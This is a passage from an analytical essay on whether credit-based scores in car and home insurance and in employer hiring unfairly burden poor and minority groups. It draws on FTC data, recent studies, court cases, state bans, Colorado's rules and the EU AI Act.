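Congress ordered the FTC's study in 2003. Five insurers, which together held 27% of the car insurance market in 2000, supplied records of policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The FTC added each customer's insurance score, race and ethnicity data from the Social Security Administration, and the median income of the customer's census tract, a small neighbourhood area. It then sorted drivers into ten equal groups by score and compared what the insurers paid out for each group.

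Before any adjustment, drivers with scores in the lowest tenth cost insurers nearly twice as much for damage to other people's property as drivers with scores in the highest tenth. Part of that gap arose because drivers with low scores also tended to look riskier on age, driving history and other standard factors. The table shows the gap after the FTC adjusted for those factors, and after it also adjusted for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income.

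| Type of cover | Cost of lowest tenth relative to highest | Also adjusted for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | 1.7 times | Slightly higher |
| Injuries to other people | 2.20 times | 2.10 times |
| Collision damage to the customer's own car | 2.03 times | 1.93 times |
| Theft, fire and other damage to the customer's own car | 1.95 times | 1.74 times |

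The gap came mostly from the number of claims, not their size. For collision cover, the tenth of people with the lowest scores filed about 12 claims a year per hundred cars, more than twice the rate of the highest tenth. Even so, most people with low scores file no claim in a given year, since 12 claims per hundred cars leave at least 88 cars without one.

Consumer groups criticized the study's data. According to the Honolulu Advertiser, they compared the study to a government study of smoking that used data selected by tobacco companies. The complaint has some merit because the policy records came from a dataset that insurance trade associations had commissioned for their own study. But the FTC also checked the results against a separate database of claims from most major car insurers and found a broadly similar pattern for the same year. In the six months after that year, the relationship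 became much flatter for collision claims, which may mean that a score loses predictive value as it ages.

### Race and neighbourhood income

African American and Hispanic drivers had much lower scores than white drivers. The median African American driver was at the 23rd percentile of all scores and the median Hispanic driver at the 32nd. Adding the score to the model raised the predicted cost of African American drivers by 10% and of Hispanic drivers by 4.2%.

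The FTC tested how much of this arose because the score acted as a proxy for race, meaning that the model gave low scores extra weight because it had no data on race itself. When the FTC estimated the score's weight with race, ethnicity and income in the model, the increases fell by 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, to 8.9% and 3.5%. It treated these drops as the proxy effect and called it small.

Even with a small proxy effect, African American drivers would face an increase of 8.9%, which a court applying the *Griggs* procedure would count at the first step. The small proxy effect helps insurers at the second step, because it suggests that the score predicts claims for reasons other than race. The third step concerns less discriminatory alternatives. FTC staff tried several ways of building a score that would predict as well with smaller racial gaps, and none succeeded, though the agency did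 not rule out that someone else could. Such an alternative may therefore have to come from other kinds of data, such as how far people drive.

The evidence on income is weaker. Of drivers in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, 15% had scores in the lowest tenth and 8% in the highest tenth. Scores predicted claims within poor, middle-income and rich neighbourhoods, so they measured more than where people lived. But the data assign the same income to everyone in a census tract, so the study cannot show how far a score reflects a driver's own poverty. This gap is important because the FTC observed in a footnote that people generally regard income as an illegitimate factor in setting car premiums. If scores carry much information about income, insurers that use them are indirectly basing premiums on income, a practice few of them would defend.

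### Home insurance premiums in 2025 and 2026

The FTC's data are now about 25 years old, and recent research has focused on home insurance. In *Pricing Protection*, Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026) linked about 70 million American home insurance policies to mortgage records and estimates of each property's disaster risk. In 2024, homeowners in the lowest fifth of credit scores paid about $550 a year more than those in the highest fifth for the same coverage, deductible and disaster risk. The difference is about 24% of the average premium. The five economists work at the Federal Reserve Board, the Philadelphia Fed and two universities, and declare no financial interest in the results. Their working paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

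The Consumer Federation of America, which campaigns for states to ban credit scoring in home insurance, gives a much larger figure. In *Penalized* (2025), it reports that insurers charge a typical homeowner with a low score $1,996, or 99 percent, more a year. A preprint, *Price signals and credit penalties in the home insurance market*, reports that homeowners with medium credit pay $792, or 39 percent, more than those with high credit for an identical policy. It uses standardised quotes from 2021 to 2024 that differ only in credit score and zip code.

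The quote studies test how an insurer's formula treats a low score, using the same method as changing one input in a loan application, while the $550 figure comes from policies that people bought. Blonz and colleagues point out that homeowners with poor credit may end up with insurers that give credit less weight, so the average gap in what people pay can be smaller than the gap in quotes. The studies also define low and high credit differently.

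Either gap adds to the extra mortgage interest a homeowner already pays because of the same credit record. Blonz and colleagues estimate that homeowners with a credit score of 800 save about 0.4% of their mortgage balance a year in interest compared with those who score 620, and a similar amount in insurance. On a balance of 200,000, each saving would be about 800 a year.

A short-lived ban in Washington State helps separate the credit score's effect on premiums from that of other differences between customers. The state's insurance commissioner barred insurers from using credit information from June 2021, arguing that pandemic relief on mortgages had made credit histories unreliable. A court overturned the rule that October because he had not justified acting by emergency order, and another ruling ended his second attempt in August 2022. The researchers followed the same mortgages through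 these changes. Relative to homeowners in the middle credit group, annual premiums under the ban fell by about $175 for those with the lowest scores and rose by about $100 for those with the highest. The ban removed about 70% of the gap between the top and bottom groups, and the gap returned when the ban ended. Insurers evidently could not use other data to reproduce most of the score's effect, at least within a few months.

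### Why would credit predict claims?

An insurer's expected cost for a home is the chance of a damaging event, times the expected damage if it happens, times the chance that the homeowner then files a claim. Credit could be related to any of the three, but Blonz and colleagues find the most support for a link to filing claims. Suppose a burst pipe does $1,500 of damage and the policy has a $1,000 deductible, so a claim would pay $500. A homeowner with savings might cover the whole bill herself to keep her claims record clean, while one without savings needs the $500 and so is more likely to file.

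Claims data by zip code fit this account. Areas with lower average credit file more claims and have higher losses relative to the amount insured, although their average claim is smaller. Area averages are only indirect evidence about individuals, and the researchers call their tests suggestive. Poor maintenance seems to explain little of the gap in premiums, since the gap persists among homes less than 15 years old. The FTC got a similar result for cars. Among the oldest cars, drivers with the lowest scores cost insurers 1.81 times as much as those with the highest, and among the newest cars the ratio was still 1.68.

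Customers' readiness to claim is a less convincing explanation in car insurance, because the FTC also found large gaps in payments for damage and injury to other people. The other driver usually starts those claims, and his savings are unrelated to the customer's credit. Other possible explanations include a cautious temperament that affects both bills and driving, the stress of money trouble, and more miles driven per car. The FTC concluded that it lacked the evidence to choose between them.

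Whether the higher premium is fair depends partly on which explanation is right. If poor credit reflects carelessness, the driver pays more for conduct she can change, but if it reflects a lack of savings, she pays more because she is poor. Even then, her claims cost the insurer more, so the price still fits the target of insured losses, though Hellman's objection may apply.

### Premiums and expected losses

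Insurers defend the score by appealing to actuarial fairness, the principle that each customer's premium should match her expected loss. A driver with a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss should pay $100, plus a share of the insurer's costs. ProgramBusiness' *Congress to Hear FTC Report on Credit-Based Insurance Scores on Friday* quotes David Snyder of the American Insurance Association, a trade group, as saying that scores "reduce subsidization of bad risks by good ones" and that most consumers therefore pay less. The FTC estimated that using scores would lower predicted costs for 59% of car insurance customers and raise them for 41%.

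Critics give two main replies. The first is that people with spotless driving records pay more because of how they pay other bills, an objection from Norma Garcia of Consumers Union quoted in Insurance Journal's *Consumer group says FTC report proves credit scoring costs minorities* (2007). The second is that if insurers need not show why a fact predicts claims, they could price by hair colour. Consumer groups argued this in a joint response to the study, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007).

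To assess both sides' claims, suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers with clean records, and each claim costs 5,000. Half the drivers have good credit and half have poor credit. The insurer knows their credit scores but not which of the drivers with poor credit are careful. Premiums cover only expected losses, not expenses or profit.

| Drivers | Chance of a claim | Expected loss | Premium with the score | Premium without it |
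|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with good credit | 6% | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 250 with poor credit, careful | 6% | 300 | 500 | 400 |
| 250 with poor credit, accident-prone | 14% | 700 | 500 | 400 |

The insurers are right that drivers with poor credit cost more on average, at 500 each compared with 300 for drivers with good credit. A ban therefore makes every driver with good credit pay 100 towards other drivers' losses. The score also makes prices more accurate overall, reducing the average gap between a driver's premium and her expected loss from 150 to 100.

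Garcia is right about the careful drivers with poor credit. They pay 100 too much without the score and 200 too much with it, so adding the score doubles the error for them even though it improves accuracy overall. The FTC acknowledged that any method of predicting risk will do this to some people. These drivers are in the same position as reliable borrowers with thin credit files.

A ban helps them, but it also gives the accident-prone drivers the same discount of 100, although they were already paying less than they cost to insure. It also raises premiums for poor people who have always paid their bills. The 8% of people in poorer neighbourhoods who had scores in the highest tenth would be among those paying more.

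Competition makes it hard for any single insurer to stop using the score. If one company starts using it while its rivals charge everyone 400, it can offer drivers with good credit 310 and attract nearly all of them. Its rivals keep the drivers with poor credit, who cost 500 each, and have to raise their price to 500 even if they never use scores. This movement of low-risk customers is one reason scores spread so quickly after the mid-1990s, and it happens whether or not anyone knows why the score predicts claims.

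The hair-colour objection goes too far if it means that insurers must prove a cause. Insurers use age as a proxy for inexperience and habits they cannot see, although age itself does not cause crashes. But an explanation would still be useful, because an insurer that knew why credit predicts accidents could measure the reason directly. Suppose the accident-prone drivers in the table are people who drive much further. An insurer that recorded mileage could charge them 700 and the careful drivers 300, and the credit score would add nothing. The careful drivers would save 200, twice what a ban would save them, and drivers with good credit would pay no more than they do now. If such a measure is available at a reasonable cost, continuing to rely on credit looks like a class penalty. Otherwise, the case for calling the score biased is much weaker, at least for someone who accepts task relevance.

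Using mileage data would also cause problems. A cleaner who drives between five houses a day would pay more than an accountant who works at home, because her job requires more driving. But that driving does expose her to accidents.

### Charging customers who don't shop around

The insurers' defence works only if premiums follow expected losses. Under price optimisation, an insurer also charges more to customers who are unlikely to compare prices or leave. For example, two drivers may each have an expected loss of 300. The insurer charges 330 to the driver who gets new quotes every year. It charges 420 to the other, who renews without looking, because its software predicts from similar customers' behaviour that she is unlikely to leave.

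Actuarial fairness does not justify the extra 90, since both drivers cost the same in claims. The practice is like setting interest rates by willingness to pay. Administrative costs do not justify it either, because a customer who switches every year probably costs more to serve than one who stays. Whether the practice hurts poorer people in particular depends on who shops around. Someone with two jobs may have less time to compare quotes, but a rich customer may not bother to compare them either.

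The loss ratio, which is the share of premiums paid out in claims, can reveal the difference. The expected ratio is about 91% for the first driver and 71% for the second. For 2000 and 2001, across four types of cover combined, the FTC reported loss ratios of 62% for white customers, 67% for Asian customers, 80% for African American customers and 81% for Hispanic customers. Insurers were therefore keeping a smaller margin on African American and Hispanic customers, which is some evidence against overcharging by race at that time. But insurers had probably set most of those premiums without credit scores, so the figures cannot show whether credit-based prices later overcharged customers.

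The recent home insurance studies do not include an equivalent comparison. The Consumer Federation of America suggests that insurers may be "price gouging" under cover of rising disaster costs. Doubled premiums for customers with low scores make that worth investigating, but the charge is true only if those customers cost insurers less than double, and the quotes include no claims data. Blonz and colleagues also lacked claims data for individual policies. Their Washington results make it unlikely that customers' shopping habits cause the gap in premiums, since those habits probably did not change when the ban began. But the results do not show why insurers give credit as much weight as they do. If part of that weight reflected a belief that people with poor credit rarely switch insurers, the ban would have removed that part too. An auditor would need loss ratios by credit group. A lower ratio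 among customers with low scores would suggest that they were paying for more than their risk.

### State limits on credit scoring

By June 2006, 48 American states had regulated insurers' use of credit information. Many followed a model law from the National Conference of Insurance Legislators, which requires insurers to tell applicants that they use credit, explain any resulting adverse decision, and recalculate the price after a credit bureau corrects an error. It also bars insurers from refusing coverage or raising rates solely because of credit. This rule is easy to satisfy because insurers almost always consider other facts too. Like Ontario's regulation for landlords, it does not limit how much weight they can give to financial information.

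A few states went further and kept credit information out of car insurance pricing. In 2006, Hawaii did this by statute, and California and Massachusetts did it through their control over rates. California, Maryland and Massachusetts ban its use in home insurance today. Blonz and colleagues found that the premium gap between homeowners with the lowest and highest credit scores was $382 in other states and about $212 smaller in those three. The remaining $170 may come from factors insurers can still use that tend to go with poor credit, such as past claims.

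These bans apply the baseline of ignoring finances to one input, credit history. They protect careful drivers and homeowners with poor credit without anyone having to prove what causes the correlation. Customers with good credit pay more as a result, about $100 a year each for those with the highest scores in Washington. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether insurance is more like an ordinary purchase or a necessity. Most states require drivers to carry liability cover, and mortgage lenders usually require home insurance, so people with poor credit often cannot avoid the higher price by going without insurance.

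Some drivers go without insurance anyway. The FTC compared claims from 1996 to 2003 in states that allowed credit-based scores and states that did not. Claims involving uninsured drivers rose relative to other injury claims only where insurers could use the scores. That would fit the theory that higher premiums push some people out of insurance, leaving the people they hit to bear some of the cost. But most of the change came before scores had affected many premiums, and the comparison group had only four states, so the evidence is weak.

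### Colorado's rules on external data

Colorado requires oversight and testing instead of banning particular inputs. In 2021 it passed a law on insurers' use of outside data about consumers and of algorithms that rely on such data. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) sets the current rules for carrying out the law. The rules first applied to life insurers, in November 2023, and have covered car and health insurers since October 15, 2025, but they do not cover home insurance.

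The rules apply to data that an insurer uses to supplement or replace traditional factors, or to infer a customer's lifestyle. The listed examples include credit scores, social media habits, location, purchasing habits, home ownership, education and court records. For life insurance, they also include a person's occupation if it has no direct relationship to sickness or death. An insurer may still use a roofer's occupation to price life cover because roofing is dangerous. If it charged a cashier more because cashiers tend to be poor, it would be using external data and would have to follow the rules.

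An insurer that uses such data must keep an inventory of every source and model, put its board or a board committee in charge of oversight, and make sure the data are "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for their purpose. It must also give a customer who receives an adverse decision enough information to do something about it. These duties still apply to the insurer when it buys a score from another company.

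Many of the listed facts are class markers, but the Colorado Division of Insurance requires insurers to test whether their data and models may result in unfair discrimination "with respect to race", and to correct any they find. A car insurer whose score led it to overcharge poor drivers of every race equally could pass these tests. The data must also be relevant, which gives those drivers some protection, but an insurer can probably meet that requirement because the score does predict claims.

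### The EU's ban on social scoring

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act restricts some uses of information based on where it came from. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned some forms of social scoring. According to the law firm Freshfields, the ban covers systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if this leads to bad treatment. The treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. Companies that break the act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

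The European Commission's draft guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published on February 4, 2025, include an example about insurance. As DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) paraphrases it, an insurer collects from a bank spending and other financial information that is unrelated to a person's eligibility for life insurance, and uses it to set the premium. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree.

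According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines exclude insurance risk scoring and credit scoring from the ban when companies carry them out lawfully and for a clearly defined purpose. Credit scores must also be based on relevant financial data, not information from an unrelated social context. It could therefore be lawful to use someone's bank records to decide on a loan but prohibited to use the same records to set a life insurance premium.

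Whether an insurer may use bank records depends on the meaning of "unrelated". Suppose a life insurer finds that customers who spend heavily on alcohol and fast food die earlier than others with similar medical histories. If data count as related whenever they predict the outcome, the insurer may use the records, and the Commission's example would cover only insurers whose data don't predict the outcome. The act's reference to the context in which the data originated suggests a stricter reading. On this reading, buying groceries and paying bills should not affect the price of people's life insurance, however well the resulting bank records predict when they will die.

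The stricter reading protects people from having all their purchases counted against them, which a test of task relevance cannot guarantee. But customers with healthy habits also lose a discount. An American-style insurance score would be a difficult case under the act. A driver's debts come from her dealings with lenders, which seems a different context from driving, but a European insurer could answer that it is scoring risk for a defined purpose with data that predict claims. The Commission's example supports the driver's side, but it concerns life insurance and a bank's spending data, and a court might treat a record of late payments differently.

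## Hiring: credit checks on job applicants

Some American employers check applicants' credit records and reject people with unpaid debts, a bankruptcy or garnished wages. Hiring decisions should be based on expected job performance, which includes honesty with the employer's money. A lender can argue that an applicant's other debts will leave less pay to cover the new loan. An employer can't make that argument, because someone who is behind on credit card payments can do warehouse work as well as anyone else. Insurers have data showing that credit scores predict claims, but employers have very little evidence that credit records predict job performance.

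### Workers dismissed over garnished wages

Early American cases about debt and employment concerned people who already had jobs. When a creditor garnishes wages, the employer must withhold the money and send it on. Before 1970, employers often fired people after a single garnishment, according to the law review article *Employers' Garnishment Policies*. A federal law then barred employers from firing anyone because of garnishment for one debt, but did not protect people whose wages were garnished for two or more.

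In *Johnson v. Pike Corporation of America* (1971), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, a black warehouseman named Edward Johnson sued his former employer under Title VII. The company required employees to manage their finances so that nobody garnished their wages. Creditors garnished Johnson's several times, and the company warned him and then dismissed him in 1968. Johnson conceded that the company had not meant the rule to discriminate and had applied it evenly.

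The court decided the case a few months after *Griggs*. It relied on surveys showing that creditors garnished the wages of minority workers substantially more often than those of other workers, so the company had to show business necessity. The company cited the clerical cost of handling garnishments, the annoyance of creditors' letters and calls, and a loss of efficiency in workers who lost part of their pay to creditors. The court held that only a worker's ability to do the job could justify the rule, so the clerical cost and the annoyance did not count. Lost efficiency was relevant in principle, but the court called it "only speculative", and the company could dismiss Johnson for being unproductive if he became so.

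This resembles the suggestion in *Dothard* that Alabama test strength directly, and it is more persuasive here because Johnson's supervisors could watch him work. An employer choosing among strangers has less evidence. The ruling is also weaker authority than it looks, because the company had already agreed to a judgment against it, including $3,173.32 in lost earnings, and the court was explaining why it approved the settlement. The court also defined business necessity very strictly, giving no weight to real costs such as the time a payroll clerk spends handling a garnishment, though it pointed out that replacing a capable warehouseman takes time too.

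The court also considered whether garnishment mainly affects the poor and only secondarily affects minorities. It accepted that black and white workers with the same income might have their wages garnished equally often, but held that this made no difference because the rule still led to the dismissal of a disproportionate number of black workers. Any harm to poor white workers was irrelevant under Title VII. Even so, the order barred the company from dismissing any employee under the rule, so it also protected white workers with the same debts, who could not have sued for that protection themselves.

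In *Wallace v. Debron Corporation* (1974), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the reasoning in *Johnson* but asked for evidence where the earlier court had relied on principle. Debron had fired Reginald Wallace, a black welder with about four years at the company, after his wages were garnished twice within twelve months. For the appeal, Debron conceded that its rule caused a disproportionate number of black workers to lose their jobs. Its personnel director stated that workers became noticeably less capable, enthusiastic and efficient when their wages were garnished.

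The judges found that this statement raised a factual question without answering it. To keep the rule, Debron would have to prove at least that it made employees more productive and that no alternative would work equally well with less effect on black workers. (Since 1991, the law has required the worker to prove that such an alternative exists.) Debron also argued that workers bring garnishment on themselves, but the court refused to assume this because studies had identified poverty as the root cause of many garnishments. The court sent the case back to the trial court, where Debron would have to prove its claim.

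*Wallace* gives the more useful test because an employer can try to prove a link between debt and work, although a manager's impression is not enough. Under *Johnson*, it is unclear whether proof that garnished workers stole more would count as evidence about their ability to do the job.

### Kaplan and Freeman

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, later sued two employers over credit checks on applicants. It lost both cases before either employer had to prove that the checks predicted anything.

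The first employer, Kaplan, ran degree programmes for students across the United States. According to the Sixth Circuit's *EEOC v. Kaplan Higher Education Corp* (2014), the company discovered that some of its financial-aid officers had stolen payments belonging to students, and that some executives had hired relatives as vendors. It then began running credit checks on applicants for senior executive posts and for posts with access to cash, company accounts or students' financial-aid information. An outside company flagged problems including bankruptcies, overdue child support, garnished wages and unpaid court judgments above $2,000. Kaplan then usually reviewed each flagged file and decided case by case.

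The EEOC alleged that the checks screened out more black applicants than white ones. The vendor did not record race, so the agency's expert, the psychologist Kevin Murphy, had to reconstruct it. Some states supplied race from their driving licence records, and others supplied licence photographs. Murphy had five people look at each photograph and assigned a race when four of them agreed. The five raters also saw the applicants' names, which they were supposed to ignore.

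The trial judge excluded this evidence, and the appeals court upheld her decision. Nobody had properly tested the method, and the sample did not match Kaplan's applicants. Murphy's sample covered 1,090 of the 4,670 people one vendor had checked, and 23.8% of the sample had failed the credit check, compared with 13.3% of the whole pool. If the sample left out more black than white applicants who had passed, the racial gap would look larger than it was.

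The Sixth Circuit opened its opinion by noting that the EEOC itself ran credit checks for 84 of its 97 positions because, according to its handbook, overdue debts "increase temptation to commit illegal or unethical acts". This shows that the EEOC and Kaplan held the same belief, but not that the belief is true. Kaplan had a legitimate reason to screen for honesty because some of its officers had stolen. But the thefts would support the credit check only if the officers who stole had worse credit than those who did not, and the opinion cites no evidence about that.

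*EEOC v. Freeman* (Fourth Circuit, 2015) involved a company that provides services for conventions and corporate events. From 2001 to 2011, it checked the credit of applicants for jobs that involved handling money or access to sensitive financial information. Most of the company's listed criteria, which also covered criminal records, led to automatic rejection.

Murphy was the EEOC's expert again. His data included only 19 applicants from after mid-October 2008, nearly all of whom had failed, although the company ran more than 300 credit checks in that period. He left out half of the company's branch offices. The trial judge examined the records of 41 people for whom the EEOC sought back pay and found at least one error or omission for 29 of them, including seven who were missing from the database. The appeals court upheld the exclusion of his reports but expressed "no opinion on the merits"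 of the EEOC's claims.

Neither court decided whether credit checks are job-related, because the EEOC failed to prove a disparity and the employers never had to justify the checks. Anyone who sues over automated screening software faces the same difficulty proving a disparity if the screening company does not record applicants' race. The researchers who audited the online lender also had to estimate race.

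### Do credit records predict job performance?

There is little direct evidence on whether credit history predicts job performance, and the results are mixed. In *Do Job Applicant Credit Histories Predict Performance Appraisal Ratings or Termination Decisions?*, Bryan and Palmer (2012) found that workers' credit histories predicted neither the ratings their managers gave them nor whether their employers had dismissed them.

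In *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores*, Bernerth and colleagues (2012) compared employees' actual credit scores with supervisors' ratings of their work. Employees with higher scores did their tasks better and gave more voluntary help at work. They also tended to be more conscientious and less agreeable. The scores did not predict workplace deviance (misconduct such as theft).

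These results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies were small, and small studies easily miss weak relationships. In a sample of 200 workers, for example, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, even though a correlation of that size accounts for only 2% of the differences in job performance between workers. Credit history could therefore be weakly related to job performance even though only one of the studies found a relationship.

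A weak connection between credit scores and job performance would not justify relying heavily on credit. If credit scores predict performance because conscientious people pay their bills, an employer can ask former managers whether the applicant was conscientious at work. As with the trailer-park address, the credit record is useful only if it adds something to that better evidence. Employers usually defend credit checks as protection against theft, but the evidence on misconduct does not support them any better. It does not rule out a link either, because few workers steal and fewer get caught, so a small study will record hardly any thefts.

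Studies of existing employees also share a weakness with studies of existing tenants, because they miss the people whom the employer refused.

Credit checks can also penalize applicants for debts caused by unemployment. Suppose a woman loses her warehouse job when the site closes, goes five months without pay and falls behind on two bills. Her credit record now looks worse than that of someone who stayed in work, although her ability and honesty haven't changed. If the next employer rejects her because of the bills, she stays out of work longer and falls further behind. An employer who reads the dates on the report can see that she missed the payments after losing her job, but software that only counts late payments doesn't use the dates.

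### A finance post and a warehouse post

The same credit record can deserve different weight in different jobs, even if it predicts theft equally well in all of them. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 fail the credit check, close to the 9.9% failure rate in most of the *Freeman* data. Suppose also that 3% of those who fail would steal from the employer, compared with 1% of those who pass. These theft rates are invented, and they imply a stronger link between failing a credit check and stealing than researchers have found.

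The check would then keep out 3 of the 12 future thieves, along with 97 honest people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a thief could steal.

| | Finance officer | Warehouse worker |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from a theft | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra chance of theft after a failed check | 2 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Extra expected loss per person hired | 1,000 | 20 |

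An extra expected loss of 1,000 is enough to make an employer cautious about hiring a finance officer, but an extra expected loss of 20 is a poor reason to refuse someone a warehouse job. The job title alone does not determine how much an employer could lose, since one dishonest worker may steal more from a warehouse full of mobile phones than from an office with a small cash box.

Even for the finance post, the employer should consider alternatives, such as requiring a second person to approve each payment. This would also guard against the nine thieves who passed the credit check. If it reduced the average loss to 5,000, the extra expected loss from hiring someone with poor credit would fall to 100. A small charity with one bookkeeper may not be able to arrange this, so a credit check is easier to defend there than at a company the size of Kaplan.

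How the employer uses the result also matters. Kaplan's reviewers could distinguish an old hospital bill from a string of unpaid court judgments, whereas an automatic rule, like most of Freeman's, treats everyone who meets a criterion the same way. But a reviewer without fixed standards may forgive a debt for an applicant he likes and hold the same debt against another. Written criteria that consider the age, size and cause of a debt would reduce both problems.

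### What happens when states ban credit checks

A ban on credit checks stops employers from rejecting applicants for poor credit, but they still have to choose someone and will turn to other information. Economists call this signal substitution, and it can hurt the people the ban is meant to help.

Suppose an employer hires anyone who seems to have at least a 75% chance of doing the job well, and 100 people apply from each of two areas. Suppose also that, unlike in the warehouse example, credit strongly predicts performance.

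| Applicants | Chance of doing the job well | With credit records | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 from the poorer area, good credit | 80% | Hired | Rejected |
| 40 from the poorer area, poor credit | 55% | Rejected | Rejected |
| 80 from the richer area, good credit | 80% | Hired | Hired |
| 20 from the richer area, poor credit | 55% | Rejected | Hired |

Without credit records, the employer judges applicants by the average for their area, which is 70% in the poorer one and 75% in the richer one. It rejects everyone from the poorer area, including 60 people whose credit records would have got them the job. The only people who benefit are the 20 from the richer area with poor credit.

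Theory alone cannot show whom a ban helps, because the outcome depends heavily on how selective the employer is. If the employer accepted anyone with at least a 70% chance of performing well, the ban would get everyone hired, including the 40 people with poor credit from the poorer area. If credit did not predict performance at all, the employer would lose no useful information by giving it up.

In *Deleting a Signal*, Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found that state bans on employer credit checks lowered the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by about 3 percentage points. Black workers hired after a ban were also more likely to lose the job involuntarily. They argue that employers learn less from interviews and other screening tools about Black applicants than about white ones, so losing the credit record hurts Black applicants more. This can happen even if employers never consider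 race or address. If an interviewer cannot tell a strong Black candidate from a weak one, the strong candidate loses the most when the employer can no longer see her clean credit record.

The rise in job losses is also indirect evidence that credit records help predict job performance. If the records were useless, employers who stopped using them should not have ended up with more hires who did not work out. Something else in those states may have caused the losses, but the rise is a reason not to conclude from the small workplace studies that credit records do not predict performance.

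Ballance, Clifford and Shoag (2020) give a more favourable account in *"No More Credit Score"*. They found that after the bans, employment rose among residents of the neighbourhoods with the lowest average credit scores. But employers asked for education and experience more often in job advertisements, and Black workers and the youngest workers did relatively worse. A ban can therefore help people with poor credit on average but leave some groups worse off.

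Cortés, Glover and Tasci (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, found that job vacancies fell by about 5.5% in occupations that the bans covered, relative to exempt ones. The fall was larger in counties where many people had poor credit, and smaller in occupations where employers had other common signals about applicants. This suggests that some employers advertised fewer jobs when they could not check applicants' credit.

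Fewer vacancies and higher employment in low-score neighbourhoods are hard to reconcile, but both findings could be true. Vacancies measure advertised jobs rather than hires, and residents of those neighbourhoods could get a larger share of fewer jobs. Each comparison also has weaknesses. Most of the bans took effect around the 2008–2009 recession, when hiring was changing for many other reasons. Comparing covered and exempt occupations in the same county reduces this problem, but finance jobs, which are often exempt, may have recovered differently from shop or warehouse jobs. The studies agree most that employers substitute other signals for credit checks, and agree less about who gains overall.

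If an employer removes the credit field from an automated screener and retrains the model, it will put more weight on whatever remains, such as schooling, address or gaps in employment. Some of these are class markers, and a greater demand for diplomas brings back the kind of requirement the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. Before making the change, the employer could run both versions on past applicants and see whom only the new version rejects. If many of them are people from poor areas with clean credit, the employer should add better evidence about them, such as a work sample or references, and remove the address too. Restoring the credit field would help those people, but it would hurt applicants with old debts who would also have done the job well.

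### State bans and their exceptions

New York State's ban on using credit history in most employment decisions took effect on April 18, 2026. FordHarrison's *New York Employers Beware* lists ten other states with similar bans: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Nevada, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. New York City has had one since 2015.

The state law applies to hiring, pay and other terms of employment. Reed Smith's *New York State Limits Employers’ Use of Credit Reports in Employment Decisions* explains that the law covers credit reports and scores as well as details that applicants supply themselves, so an employer cannot avoid the ban by asking about debts on its application form. Seyfarth's *New York State Bans the Use of Credit Checks* (2026) adds that background-screening companies may not supply credit history unless an exemption applies. This matters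 for automated hiring because the employer may not know everything that goes into a score it buys.

The exemptions include some jobs in law enforcement and jobs that require a security clearance, according to the Yonkers Times' *Ban on Use of Credit Checks for Employment Decisions*. As under the city's law, employers may also run credit checks on people who have signing authority over at least $10,000 of other people's money, or who can commit the employer to financial agreements of that size. This would cover a finance officer who releases large payments but not a warehouse worker, and probably not a shop cashier, who handles money but has no such authority.

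A threshold like this fits the calculation for the two posts because it allows credit checks where a dishonest employee could do serious damage. But even in exempt jobs, the employer does not have to show that credit predicts dishonesty.

State bans on credit checks also protect applicants whom Title VII does not. A white warehouse applicant with poor credit is protected without having to show that the checks disproportionately harm any racial group. But New York has good reason, based on studies of earlier bans, to monitor what employers use instead.

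### The federal position in 2026

Where no state ban applies, a rejected applicant has to rely mainly on Title VII's disparate-impact rule, which the federal government has largely stopped enforcing. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the EEOC in June, treats background checks as presumptively job-related. It requires an employer to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Under that standard, Pike Corporation could probably have defended its garnishment rule by citing the paperwork, which the court in *Johnson* refused to consider.

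The Office of Legal Counsel would also require the applicant to prove that the practice, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity. An employer could then argue that unequal wealth caused the gap and the credit check only recorded it. Judge Kelley rejected a similar argument for the time being in the SafeRent case. Any less discriminatory alternative would also have to be equally effective for the employer.

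The lawyers' main concern is that fear of liability leads employers to make decisions based on race, a concern the CFPB also raised about lenders. They cite New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The concern has some force when exam results are already in, but less for a credit check, because an employer can stop using one for every future applicant without looking at anyone's race. However, the opinion treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. An employer who accepts that view would be safer dropping the check on the ground that it does not predict performance, which is also a better reason.

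The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The EEOC is now acting on the same view as the opinion. It has sent the White House a final rule to withdraw its 1978 interpretive guidance on how employers can show that a selection procedure with a disparate impact is job-related. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the agency's agenda projected that the rule would take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal, not yet open for public comment, would end the duty to keep data on how selection procedures affect each race and sex, which would make disparities harder to prove.

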